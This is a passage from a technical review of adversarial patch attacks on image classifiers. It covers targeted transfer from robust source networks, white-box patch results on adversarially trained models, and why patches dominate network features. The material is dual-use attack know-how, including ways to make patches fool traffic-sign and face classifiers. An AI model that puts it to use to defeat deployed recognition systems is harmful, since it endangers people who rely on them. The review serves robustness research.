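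They picked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, and assigned each a different wrong class as its target. They then optimised a perturbation of the whole picture on each source network and counted how often other networks predicted the target class. For the results below, the perturbation was capped at 16/255. None of the networks in the table were adversarially trained.

| Network under attack | Ordinary source | Source trained at L2 cap 0.1 | Source trained at L2 cap 1 |
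|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 (version 2) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| MobileNet v2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The source trained at 0.1 did better than the ordinary one against every network. The gain in percentage points was largest for the ResNet-50, but the relative gain was largest for the two transformers. The success rate rose about ninefold for ViT and 28-fold for CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), though both started very low. This may help explain why the transformers that Kumar and Agarwal tested rarely output a patch's target, even though they had no adversarial training. The patches came from ordinary convolutional networks, which are poor sources for attacks on transformers.

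*Everywhere Attack* (2025) found the same advantage. A standard attack computed on a slightly robust ResNet-50 made a Swin transformer output the target in 23.2% of pictures, and an improved attack raised this to 41.6%.

To find out why, Springer and colleagues looked at the features a network uses for its decision, which are the values in the layer just before the class scores. They perturbed one picture until its features in the source network matched those of an unrelated picture. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two pictures' features in another network. A similarity of 1 means that the features point in the same direction. In VGG16, the average similarity was 0.333 with an ordinary source, 0.528 with a source trained at 0.1, and 0.333 again with one trained at 5. In ViT, it also rose and then fell, from 0.066 to 0.206 to 0.086.

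Springer and colleagues conclude that slightly robust networks share many features with all the ordinary networks they tested, while ordinary networks share fewer with each other. They suggest that a network made robust beyond a certain point uses so few non-robust features that attacks made on it leave much of what an ordinary network relies on untouched.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) offers a different account based on two properties of the source network: how smooth it is and how closely its gradient matches that of the network under attack. In a smooth network, the gradient changes little between nearby pictures, so an attack direction is less likely to depend on the exact picture it was computed on. On this account, light adversarial training makes the source smoother with little loss of similarity, while heavier training makes its gradients less like those of ordinary networks.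 The paper also describes strong source models built by other means, such as penalising large gradients during training.

If a slightly robust source gives better transfer mainly because it is smoother, this isn't good evidence that the networks share features. The feature-matching test doesn't rule out this explanation, because it also depends on a perturbation optimised on the source, and a smoother source could improve the test's results too.

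### When the network under attack is robust

In the experiment closest to the patch result, Springer and colleagues attacked five robust networks (DenseNet-161, VGG16, MobileNet v2, ResNeXt-50 and ShuffleNet v2), all trained on perturbations with an L2 size of at most 3. Targeted attacks made on ordinary models did not transfer to them. Small perturbations don't explain this, because changing every colour value by 16/255 gives an L2 size of about 24, eight times the training cap.

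Targeted success against these five networks rose substantially as the source became more robust. The best source against ordinary networks was usually only slightly robust, but sources with much stronger adversarial training did better against these five. Springer and colleagues show the rates only as curves, so the exact improvement is hard to determine. The pattern is what one would expect if robust networks respond to features that ordinary sources seldom use.

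If ImageNet-Patch's targets fail because of the source networks, patches made on robust networks should steer other robust networks toward the target class more often than patches made on ordinary ones, given the same patch size, positions and photographs. No published experiment appears to have compared the two using targeted patches on image classifiers. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many transfer studies count only untargeted success because targeted transfer on ImageNet is so rare, which may partly explain the gap.

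### Evidence from untargeted attacks

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared attacks made on ordinary and robust source networks. They adversarially trained 36 network designs, then used four small designs as sources and eight larger ones as the networks under attack, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The attacks were untargeted and capped at 16/255. Attacks from ordinary sources lowered the robust networks' accuracy from about 64% on clean pictures to 48.09%, while attacks from robust sources lowered it to 13.16%.

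Attacks made on robust networks lower the accuracy of robust networks by about 51 points, compared with 16 for attacks made on ordinary networks. But they also lower the accuracy of ordinary networks by about 52 points, so they seem damaging in general rather than especially suited to robust networks. Wang and colleagues warn that when untargeted tests allow changes this large, general distortion of the picture can look like a weakness that the networks share.

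Their own tests with a perturbation cap of 4/255 are more convincing on this point. Untargeted PGD attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 caused errors in only 0.4% of pictures on a robust ResNet-50, while attacks made on robust networks of three other designs caused errors in 6.8% to 7.4%. Attacks therefore transferred much better from a robust network of a different design than from an ordinary network of the same design. These rates are still low, since an attacker with direct access to the robust ResNet-50 reached 32.2%.

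*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy and picked one from each tenth of the ranking as a source for attacks. It found no clear link between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transferred. It compared only defended models, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that robust sources work better than ordinary ones. With so few sources, the comparison could also easily miss a moderate effect.

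### Shared features may not mean shared targets

An untargeted attack can succeed by disturbing features that two robust networks share. A targeted patch also needs both networks to associate those features with the same class, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, largely the same image changes leave features unchanged, even in networks with different architectures.

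Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, used four measures to confirm that the features of ImageNet networks become more similar as robustness increases. But the networks' predictions on ordinary pictures agreed less often. The researchers traced this disagreement to the final layer, which turns features into class scores, and found that retraining it made the predictions more similar.

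A patch made on one robust network could change the right features in another and still fail to produce the target class, because the second network weighs those features differently. Optimising the patch on several robust networks at once might help, since it would then have to raise the target class's score under several final layers.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work that uses actual patches. It attacks models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The results on image classifiers made the researchers want a robust source model, but adversarially training such a large model would have taken too much computation. Instead, they imitate the effect of adversarial training while making the patch. They add small, invisible changes to each camera image to counteract the patch, and train the patch to work despite them. The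 resulting patches transfer to models the attacker had no access to.

This shows that the idea of a hardened source can carry over from whole-picture perturbations to patches, but it doesn't test the prediction. The attacks are untargeted, the method combines a hardened source with several other improvements, and it is designed to transfer attacks between robot models rather than between adversarially trained classifiers.

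Researchers could test directly whether the choice of source networks matters by remaking the ten ImageNet-Patch patches on a few robust networks, pasting them into the same 5,000 photographs and measuring targeted success on other robust networks. If success rose well above the original 0.3% to 0.5%, the choice of source networks would explain at least part of the original low rate. If it didn't, the features that robust networks use to recognize a class might differ too much for a patch to transfer, or a patch of that size might be unable to raise the target class's score far enough in any of them.

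## Patches optimised against the robust model itself

An attacker who has the robust model's gradients can optimise a patch directly against it, so the patch doesn't need to transfer from another model. Most published attacks of this kind were untargeted, and they made the model misclassify the great majority of images. The results of the few that targeted a particular class are harder to interpret.

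### One small patch in the worst position

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) tests patch attacks on three network designs, each in an ordinary version and a version adversarially trained at 4/255. The designs are ResNet-50; DeiT-S, a transformer that splits the image into tiles of 16×16 pixels; and XCiT-S, a related design that also has convolutional layers. The patch was the size of one tile, which is 256 pixels or about 0.5% of the image. The patches in ImageNet-Patch cover almost ten times that area.

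For each picture, the attack tried to raise

loss = (highest score among the wrong classes) − (score of the correct class)

The loss is the correct class's logit margin with the sign reversed, so the network misclassifies the image once the loss is above zero. The attack has no target class and raises the logit of whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

The search covered 365 positions. The patch filled exactly one tile in 196 of them and sat on a point where four tiles meet in the other 169. The attack ran 20 steps of a PGD variant at every position, then another 480 at each of the fifth with the highest loss (about 73 positions), for a total of roughly 42,000 gradient steps per picture. Croce and Hein did this for 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted a picture as correct only if the network withstood both kinds of patch.

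| Network | Ordinary version, with patch | Robust version, no patch | Robust version, with patch | Points lost by robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 0.0% | 66.4% | 21.4% | 45.0 |
| XCiT-S | 4.1% | 72.8% | 18.7% | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 68.2% | 14.5% | 53.7 |

Adversarial training helps here, since ordinary networks classify almost no patched images correctly. But a patch covering 0.5% of the image still removes between two thirds and four fifths of the robust networks' accuracy. The patch also harms the robust ResNet-50 much more than the invisible changes that network was trained on, which leave it 36.7% accurate.

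The robust ResNet-50s that Pintor and colleagues tested lost only 13.0 to 15.5 points of accuracy, even though the patch was much larger. Gradients explain only part of the difference between this result and Croce and Hein's. Croce and Hein also made the attack easier by fitting each patch to a single image, choosing its position and counting any misclassification as a success.

The attack is untargeted, so the results don't show whether an attacker could make the networks predict a particular wrong class. Croce and Hein don't report which wrong classes the networks predicted.

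The accuracies with a patch are also upper limits, because a stronger attack might lower them further. Other researchers had reported that an ordinary DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, kept 13.1% accuracy when a 16×16 patch was in the top left corner. Croce and Hein reduced that to 0% with the same patch size and position, just by improving the optimisation. A similar drop remains possible for the robust networks.

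### Differences between robust networks

Croce and Hein ran the same patch attack on four more robust networks. The table also gives accuracy under two other attacks, one that makes invisible changes of up to 4/255 and one that can set any 100 pixels to any colour.

| Robust network | No attack | Invisible changes | 16×16 patch | 100 free pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.2% | 36.7% | 14.5% | 5.7% |
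| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9% | 36.7% | 16.3% | 6.6% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.2% | 38.2% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9% | 44.0% | 17.1% | 14.5% |
| XCiT-S | 72.8% | 41.7% | 18.7% | 20.8% |
| DeiT-S | 66.4% | 35.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% | 21.9% | 16.4% |

WideResNet-50-2 is a wider ResNet that Salman and colleagues trained. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with several features taken from transformers. The modified ResNet-50 has two of these features, including a first layer that processes the image in separate tiles.

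With 1,000 pictures, each figure in the patch column is uncertain by about two and a half points either way. The four ResNets are therefore hard to tell apart, but the gap of more than seven points between the original ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T is probably real.

Resistance to invisible changes poorly predicts resistance to patches. Of the seven networks, DeiT-S is the weakest against invisible changes but the second strongest against the patch. The modified ResNet-50 beats the retrained one by 7.3 points on invisible changes but by only 0.8 points on patches. A developer who picks the network with the best score on a leaderboard of norm-bounded attacks may therefore gain very little against patches.

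The networks also differ in how much it matters whether the altered pixels form a block. Altering 100 pixels anywhere in the picture harms the original ResNet-50 more than altering a block of 256, whereas the block is slightly more harmful to DeiT-S and XCiT-S.

### Where a patch does the most damage

Croce and Hein also mapped how the attack's success depends on position. They ran 100 steps at each of the 365 positions and coloured each one by the loss reached, with brighter colours for higher losses.

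On the robust networks, the map's bright areas lie over the parts of the object that identify its class, so the map resembles an outline of what the network relies on. The ordinary networks show no such pattern. For the ordinary DeiT-S, the patch's alignment with the tile grid matters most. A patch that fills one tile reaches a much higher loss than one spread over four, although both reduce accuracy to zero. The robust DeiT-S doesn't show this effect.

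A possible reason is that an ordinary network reacts so strongly to an optimised pattern that the pattern works almost anywhere, and covering the object adds little. In a robust network, the pattern may be too weak to succeed by itself, so the attack does best where it also removes evidence for the correct class. The maps are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Croce and Hein show them for only a handful of pictures and don't measure how well the bright areas match the object. They also scale the colours separately for each network and picture, so the colours can be used to compare positions within one map but not the strength of the attack across networks.

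Kimhi and colleagues reported error rates for different patch positions, though with patches made on ordinary networks. Across three patches at two sizes, placing the patch over the object rather than at a random position raised the robust ResNet-50's error rate by 2 to 6 percentage points and the ordinary one's by 2 to 7. As a proportion of the error rate at random positions, the robust network's increase was larger in five of the six cases. With the full-size keyboard patch, for example, errors rose by about a quarter in the robust network and an eighth in the ordinary one. This agrees with the maps, but the differences are small and the published rates are rounded to whole percentages.

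An attack can fool even a robust network without covering the object. Croce and Hein also optimised a frame two pixels wide around the edge of the picture, where it hides very little of most objects. The seven robust networks were only 18.7% to 25.8% accurate with the frame. The frame has 1,776 pixels, about seven times as many as the patch, but most of these errors must still come from what it contains rather than what it hides. Some of the errors in ImageNet-Patch may also come from what the patches contain.

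### Faces and traffic signs

Wu and colleagues ran their attacks on smaller tasks: classifying photographs of ten people and 16 kinds of traffic sign. Besides plain adversarial training, they tried a curriculum in which the cap on perturbation size starts at 4/255 and doubles in stages to 32/255. If networks trained on norm-bounded perturbations failed against visible changes only because the cap was too low, the larger caps should have helped.

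The network most resistant to the eyeglass frames was trained without the curriculum, at a cap of 8/255. The curriculum networks were generally more accurate on unaltered faces but much less resistant to the frames, even at 32/255. On stop signs, a curriculum network trained with a cap of 16/255 did best. After 1,000 attack steps with stickers, it recognised 17 of the 40 signs (42.5%), while the ordinary network recognised 10 (25%). The same network was 92.5% accurate on the full set of signs under invisible changes of 4/255.

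Wu and colleagues also tested universal targeted patches. Of the published experiments with access to the network under attack, this is the closest to ImageNet-Patch. They followed the method of Brown and colleagues, with a square patch placed at random positions and angles. They used 27 photographs to make each patch for faces and 15 to make each patch for signs. The table shows accuracy on pictures from classes other than the target, by the share of the picture that the patch covers.

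| Training | Faces, no patch | Faces, 5% | Faces, 10% | Faces, 20% | Signs, no patch | Signs, 5% | Signs, 10% | Signs, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% | 98.4% | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.2% | 10.5% | 99.0% | 82.1% | 64.5% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.5% | 28.0% | 23.5% | 18.6% | 95.6% | 76.7% | 62.9% | 37.4% |
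| Curriculum, 16/255 | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% | 96.8% | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% |

On traffic signs, norm-bounded training helps at nearly every patch size, and the curriculum network does best. On faces, a patch covering 5% of the picture harms the norm-trained networks far more than the ordinary one. This gradually reverses as the patch grows. Of the eight norm-trained face networks that Wu and colleagues tested, two are more accurate than the ordinary one at 10% coverage, and seven are at 15%. The norm-trained face networks may be more vulnerable to small patches because they depend on a few large features, such as the eyes, which a small patch can cover, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

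The published results for these patches include only accuracy, so it isn't clear how many of the errors were the target class. The curriculum network's accuracy on faces with the smallest patch was 48.3%, so the target rate could be anywhere from zero to 51.7%. The face test has only ten people, so about one error in nine would match the target by chance, compared with one in 999 on ImageNet. A high targeted success rate in this test would therefore be weaker evidence of targeting than the same rate on ImageNet.

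Networks that Wu and colleagues trained on visible rectangles resisted all three attacks much better, but that training differs from the norm-bounded kind examined here.

### Targeted patches on a robust ImageNet network

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence that an attacker can make a robust model predict a chosen class. Unlike the patches in ImageNet-Patch, its patches are optimised against the robust model itself. The method doesn't use gradients. Instead, the attacker submits altered pictures to the network, reads the scores and uses them to improve the next attempt.

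Yang and colleagues first made 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took training photographs of a class, kept the regions that an ordinary network (VGG19) relied on to recognise it, and recorded which of the network's features tended to occur together in those regions. They then generated new images with the same statistics. The textures for "leopard", for instance, contain leopard-like patterns but no whole leopard.

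To attack a photograph, a small neural network picks one of the target class's textures, cuts a square from it and chooses where to paste the square. The network learns by trial and error, and its reward increases with the probability the classifier gives the target class. If the classifier still doesn't predict that class, a second network adds another square, and this repeats up to a limit of ten squares.

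The robust model was an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with extra layers to remove noise from its internal features. It was 61.6% accurate on unaltered pictures. The table compares it with an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 pictures.

| Size of each square | Robust: target predicted | Robust: average area covered | Ordinary: target predicted | Ordinary: average area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of picture | 84.0% | 9.7% | 97.6% | 7.8% |
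| 4% of picture | 94.6% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 10.0% |
| 10% of picture | 99.3% | 20.9% | 100.0% | 15.4% |

Patches optimised against the robust model itself are a clear exception to the pattern in ImageNet-Patch. Attacking the robust network takes a quarter to a third more patch area and 41% to 85% more attempts, but with enough of both, the network outputs the attacker's class almost every time.

The conditions are much easier for the attacker than in ImageNet-Patch. The squares cover two to four times as much of the picture as an ImageNet-Patch patch, they can go in several places, and the attacker chooses them separately for each photograph. They also contain material that resembles the target. When leopard fur covers a fifth of a picture, "leopard" is not an absurd answer, and some people might mention the fur too.

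The experiment bears on why patches fail to transfer, because textures made with an ordinary network steered a robust network's predictions. Such patterns can therefore contain features that a robust network responds to, at least when they imitate the target's real texture and the attacker can check the robust network's scores while placing them.

Yang and colleagues also attacked the robust network with up to three rectangles of plain colour, with puzzling results. The rectangles produced the target class in 38.3% of pictures while covering only 6.4% of the area, compared with 25.9% of pictures and 18.5% of the area on the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers had expected such rectangles to do poorly in targeted attacks because they hide parts of the picture and add no evidence for another class.

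In the untargeted version, plain rectangles covering an average of 0.48% of the picture reduced the robust network's accuracy to zero, while the ordinary ResNet-50 required 5.4%. Croce and Hein's optimised patches cover about the same area as the rectangles used on the robust network, but they left other robust networks with 14.5% to 21.9% accuracy. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues report an average and could use a larger area on difficult pictures. Still, it is surprising that plain colour would work better than an optimised pattern, and Yang and colleagues don't explain it. Their robust network may be unusually sensitive to blocks of colour, in which case its results with textures might not carry over to other robust models either.

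### No universal targeted test on robust ImageNet models

No published study appears to have optimised a universal targeted patch on an adversarially trained ImageNet model and reported how often that model predicted the target. Such an experiment would show most directly whether the 0.3% to 0.5% in ImageNet-Patch is due to a property of robust models or to the attacker's lack of access to them.

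Results from attacks on one image at a time can't fill this gap, because Brown and colleagues found that universal targeted patches have to be much larger. A robust model that is fooled by 256 pixels in Croce and Hein's test might still resist a universal patch of 2,500 pixels.

The comparison missing for robust models has been made for ordinary ones, and patches succeeded far more often when optimised on the attacked network itself. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, made universal 50×50 patches for ten random target classes and pasted them at random positions, much as in ImageNet-Patch. When they optimised the patches on a ResNet and transferred them to a VGG network, the best method produced the target class in 3.3% of images. When they optimised them on the VGG network itself, using 100,000 queries for its scores and no gradients, the rate was 72.9%.

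A model that is rarely fooled by transferred patches can therefore still be fooled very often by patches optimised against it directly. It is unknown whether this is true of robust models, because Croce and colleagues ran all their ImageNet patch attacks, including targeted patches for single pictures, on ordinary networks. When the attack could use gradients and place the patch anywhere, a 40×40 patch made the VGG network predict the target in 99.4% of pictures and the ResNet in 94.8%.

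Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, came close to the missing test, which is to measure how well targeted patches work on the robust model they were optimised against. They used an image generator to make universal targeted patches that cover a sixteenth of the picture and look like recognisable things. In one experiment they optimised the patches on seven networks at once, two of them robust ResNet-50s. But they measured success only on an eighth network, an ordinary ResNet-50, where many of the patches failed and a sizable fraction gave the target class an average probability above 0.1. They don't report how the patches did on the two robust networks.

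As a control, they shrank ordinary photographs of the target class to the size of a patch and pasted them into other pictures. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave the target an average probability of only 0.24%. A small picture of the target is therefore a very weak attack on an ordinary network, and an optimised patch must contain something much stronger. If robust networks ignore most of what makes optimised patches stronger than photographs, a universal patch might have little effect on them even when the attacker has their gradients, but no one has measured this.

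*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a more recent targeted test that uses only natural material. The method cuts pieces from six photographs, none of which the model assigns to the target class, and combines them into one image. An ordinary ResNet-50 predicted the target for 71.0% of classes, with an average probability of 0.62. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 did so for 42.9% of classes, with an average of 0.19. The target's probability exceeded one half for 62.6% of classes in the ordinary network and 11.3% in the robust one.

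The pieces make up the whole image, leaving no original object to compete with them, so this isn't a patch attack. But it shows that an image can steer a robust model towards a chosen class without containing any single picture that the model classifies as that class. Even with control of the entire image, the method fails for more than half of the classes, and when it succeeds, the robust model usually assigns the target a low probability.

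## How much of a class score a small region can change

Poor transfer is one possible explanation for the missing target class. Another is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to each pixel, so no pattern in a small square can change the scores enough. If transfer is the whole problem, a patch optimised on the robust network itself should produce its target class about as often as a patch optimised and tested on an ordinary network. If low sensitivity is the problem, access to the robust network's gradients won't help the attacker much.

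### A linear estimate

The linear approximation used above for transfer attacks also gives a rough estimate of a patch's effect. Let G be the sum of the absolute gradients of a class's logit margin over all 150,528 input values, and suppose for now that each value contributes equally to G.

An L∞ attack at 4/255 moves every value by 4/255 in the harmful direction, so it shifts the margin by 4/255 × G, or 0.0157G. A patch can move a value v all the way to 0 or to 1, which is a change of v or 1 − v. If both directions are equally likely, the average change is 0.5, whatever v is. A 50×50 patch has 7,500 values and therefore shifts the margin by

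0.5 × (7,500 / 150,528) × G = 0.0249G

The same calculation for a 16×16 patch, which has 768 values, gives 0.0026G. The last column of the table lists the L∞ cap that would shift the margin by the same amount.

| Change | Values changed | Change per value | L2 size | Shift in margin | Equivalent L∞ cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture at 4/255 | 150,528 | 0.0157 | 6 | 0.0157G | 4/255 |
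| 50×50 patch | 7,500 | 0.5 | 43 | 0.0249G | 6.4/255 |
| 16×16 patch | 768 | 0.5 | 14 | 0.0026G | 0.65/255 |

By this estimate, a 50×50 patch should be somewhat harder for a network trained at 4/255 to resist than its training attacks, and a 16×16 patch should be nearly harmless.

A patch shifts the margin less than its L2 size suggests, at least while the linear estimate holds. A common L2 cap in training is 3, and an attack of that size can spread its changes over the whole picture, which shifts the margin by 0.0077G. The larger patch has an L2 size of 43, about 14 times the cap, but shifts the margin only about three times as far as that attack. The smaller patch has an L2 size of 14, nearly five times the cap, but shifts the margin only a third as far as that attack.

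The estimate also favors the attacker by assuming that every value in every picture can be changed in the best direction, which a universal patch can't do.

### How much adversarial training lowers sensitivity

The same patch has less effect on a robust network if that network has a smaller G, and measurements suggest that its G is much smaller. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the summed absolute gradient of the loss on 10,000 ImageNet images. It averages 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for a robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues. For Swin-B, a transformer, it averages 3,892 for the ordinary version and 37 for the robust one.

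The loss is an imperfect measure of the margin because it flattens out when a network is confident. On the few pictures where the ordinary ResNet-50 withstood an attack, its loss gradient averaged only 0.03, lower than the robust network's. But measuring the gradient of class scores gives a similar result. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) compares ResNet18 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The summed gradient of the correct class's score in the adversarially trained network was 1.94% of the ordinary network's, so both comparisons of ResNets show roughly a fiftyfold reduction.

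Low sensitivity also seems to cause much of the robustness to invisible changes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B only on unmodified pictures, with a penalty on the summed gradient. The network reached 51.6% robust accuracy at 4/255, against 56.1% with adversarial training. The penalty worked only in networks with smooth activation functions, and a standard ResNet-50, which lacks them, reached 6.8%.

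An attacker doesn't need to move a robust network's scores as far, though, because the gaps between them are smaller. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) found that the gap between the two highest scores in a robust CIFAR-10 network is often close to zero and rarely above 5. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks with ordinary counterparts and found that the robust ones are generally less confident, even on clean pictures.

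The networks of Chen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the robust network's smaller lead offsets its lower sensitivity. On correctly classified pictures, average confidence is 96.7% for the ordinary network and 77.1% for the robust one. A picture with exactly those confidences would have a lead over the runner-up of at least 3.4 in the ordinary network and 1.2 in the robust one. The true difference in leads may be larger, because increasing an already large lead barely raises confidence. Still, a threefold drop in the lead offsets only a small part of a fiftyfold drop in sensitivity.

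### Where the estimate fails

The estimate is wrong for small patches. In Croce and Hein's white-box attacks, a 16×16 patch caused more errors in robust networks than invisible changes at 4/255 did, although by the estimate the patch should have had only a sixth of the effect.

One reason is that sensitivity is uneven across the image. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why L∞ training should concentrate it. If the loss is approximated as linear, the worst attack that changes each input value by at most ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training against that attack therefore acts like a penalty on this sum, which favours a few large gradient entries over many small ones.

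Suppose two pixels carry the same clue, one with a contrast of 1 and the other with a contrast of 0.9, and a linear classifier needs a total response of 1. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights is minimized by a weight of 1 on the first pixel and 0 on the second. A penalty on the sum of the squared weights is minimized by weights of about 0.55 and 0.50. Covering the first pixel removes the whole response under the first penalty and about 55% of it under the second.

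Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit where the amount of data and number of neurons grow to infinity and the cap shrinks to zero. For deep networks they have only measurements, which agree with the theory. Gradients become smaller and sparser in adversarially trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As the theory suggests, training with an L2 cap instead did not make them sparser. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) had already proposed that L∞ training makes a network rely on fewer pixels.

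Chen and colleagues measure how concentrated the sensitivity is with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all pixels are equally sensitive and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the sensitivity. The coefficient is 0.544 in their ordinary network and 0.933 in the robust one, which is as uneven as if 7% of the pixels shared all the sensitivity equally. But a patch covers a block of pixels, and the coefficient for whole blocks rises only from 0.328 in the ordinary network to 0.565 in the robust one, which is as uneven as if 44% of the blocks shared all the sensitivity equally.

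To match an L∞ attack at 4/255, a 16×16 patch must cover an area about six times as sensitive as the average. If 44% of the blocks shared all the sensitivity equally, those blocks would be only 2.3 times as sensitive as average. If 7% of the pixels shared it equally, a patch could cover an area 15 times as sensitive as average, but only if those pixels were side by side. Real pictures have peaks in sensitivity that these simple models leave out, so concentrated sensitivity may explain why small patches succeed on some pictures, but it probably doesn't explain all of their success.

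The other reason is that a network isn't linear over large changes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, use an exact version of the estimate, which for the margin reads

change in margin = (average gradient on the straight path from x to x′) · (x′ − x)

where x′ is the patched picture. The linear estimate uses the gradient at the start of this path as if it held all the way along. When a patch shifts values by 0.5, the picture leaves the 4/255 cap after about 3% of the path, and adversarial training puts no direct limit on the gradient beyond that point. Many networks also contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. A unit that responds to stripes has no gradient in a picture without stripes, but a striped patch can still switch it on.

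No published measurement appears to show how much of a patch's effect on robust networks comes from concentration and how much from this nonlinearity.

### How a patch takes over an ordinary network

Yu and colleagues also explain how one small square can override a whole photograph. The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50 produces a grid of 7×7 locations, with a long list of numbers, the feature vector f, at each one. The network averages the 49 vectors and compares the result with a weight vector w for each class:

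Z_y = average over locations of (f · w_y) + b_y

where b_y is a constant. A feature vector's influence on the average grows with its length (its norm), and the formula sets no limit on that length. Suppose 48 locations each favour "banana" over "toaster" by 4. If the patch's location favours "toaster" by more than 192, the average favours "toaster" too.

A patch needs such long vectors because its influence is local. Although each location in the final grid can respond to a large part of the picture, it responds mostly to a small area at the center of that part, and the influence of other pixels falls off roughly like a bell curve. The patch therefore leaves most of the 49 vectors nearly unchanged, and the few it does change have to outweigh them.

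Yu and colleagues calculate how long these vectors must be, assuming that the original features point exactly towards the correct class, the two classes' weight vectors are perpendicular, and the patch pushes in the best possible direction. If the patch could change all 49 vectors equally, each change would need to be only 0.71 times as long as an average clean vector. With the bell-shaped influence of a patch covering 5% of the picture, the largest change must be at least 2.2 times as long. This held for 99.2% of the pictures tested on an ordinary ResNet-50. The ratio also grows with depth, from 1.05 at the end of the network's first stage to 1.80, 2.98 and 3.39 at the end of the next three, so the patch's influence builds up from layer to layer.

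To test whether patches depend on these long vectors, the researchers went through many layers of the network and shortened every vector that was longer than average to the average length. They then optimised new universal patches against the modified network, with "toaster" as the target.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.1% | 0.3% |
| Vectors limited to the average length | 72.4% | 58.6% |
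| Vectors limited to 1.1 times the average | 73.3% | 59.6% |

This is strong evidence that long vectors cause most of the damage in ordinary convolutional networks, since the attacker knew about the limit and still couldn't get around it. *PatchGuard* (2020) also attributes the success of patches to very large local feature values and simple averaging. Transformers instead combine their tiles using attention weights, which set how much each tile contributes. According to *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a patch dominates a transformer by drawing attention towards its own tile.

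### Whether patches dominate robust networks in the same way

Nobody appears to have measured the length of feature vectors at the patch location in a network trained on norm-bounded perturbations. However, Yu and colleagues combined their limit on vector length with Wu and colleagues' training on visible rectangles. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under patch attack was 46.9% with the rectangle training alone, 54.7% with the limit alone and 68.0% with both. Long vectors therefore probably still did harm after training on visible rectangles. Norm-bounded training doesn't include such rectangles, but it may change the features in other ways.

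*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) provides the closest measurement on norm-trained networks, comparing the feature vectors of clean and attacked pictures. Attacks on ordinary networks produce vectors that hardly overlap with those of clean pictures, while attacks on adversarially trained networks produce vectors that stay within the clean range. The attacks that still succeed on adversarially trained networks therefore seem to turn one feature found in clean pictures into another.

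If patches behaved the same way, a robust network would rarely produce a vector long enough to outweigh the other 48 locations, so it would be hard for a small patch to force a particular class. This is an inference, because the comparison was made by eye on a two-dimensional projection of the vectors and didn't include patches.

### Removing evidence and supplying it

A patch can cause an error just by hiding or weakening the evidence for the correct class, but a targeted attack must also add enough evidence for the target class to raise its score above every other class's.

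Suppose a robust network gives a photograph of a dog the scores 6 for "golden retriever", 5 for "Labrador retriever", 3 for "tennis ball" and −1 for "banana". A patch over part of the dog's face lowers the golden retriever score to 3.5 and the Labrador score to 4. The network now misclassifies the dog as a Labrador retriever, although the patch has added no evidence for any class. To make the network predict "banana", the patch would also have to raise that score by more than 5. Even if the patch hid the dog completely, it would have to raise the "banana" score by more than 4 to beat "tennis ball".

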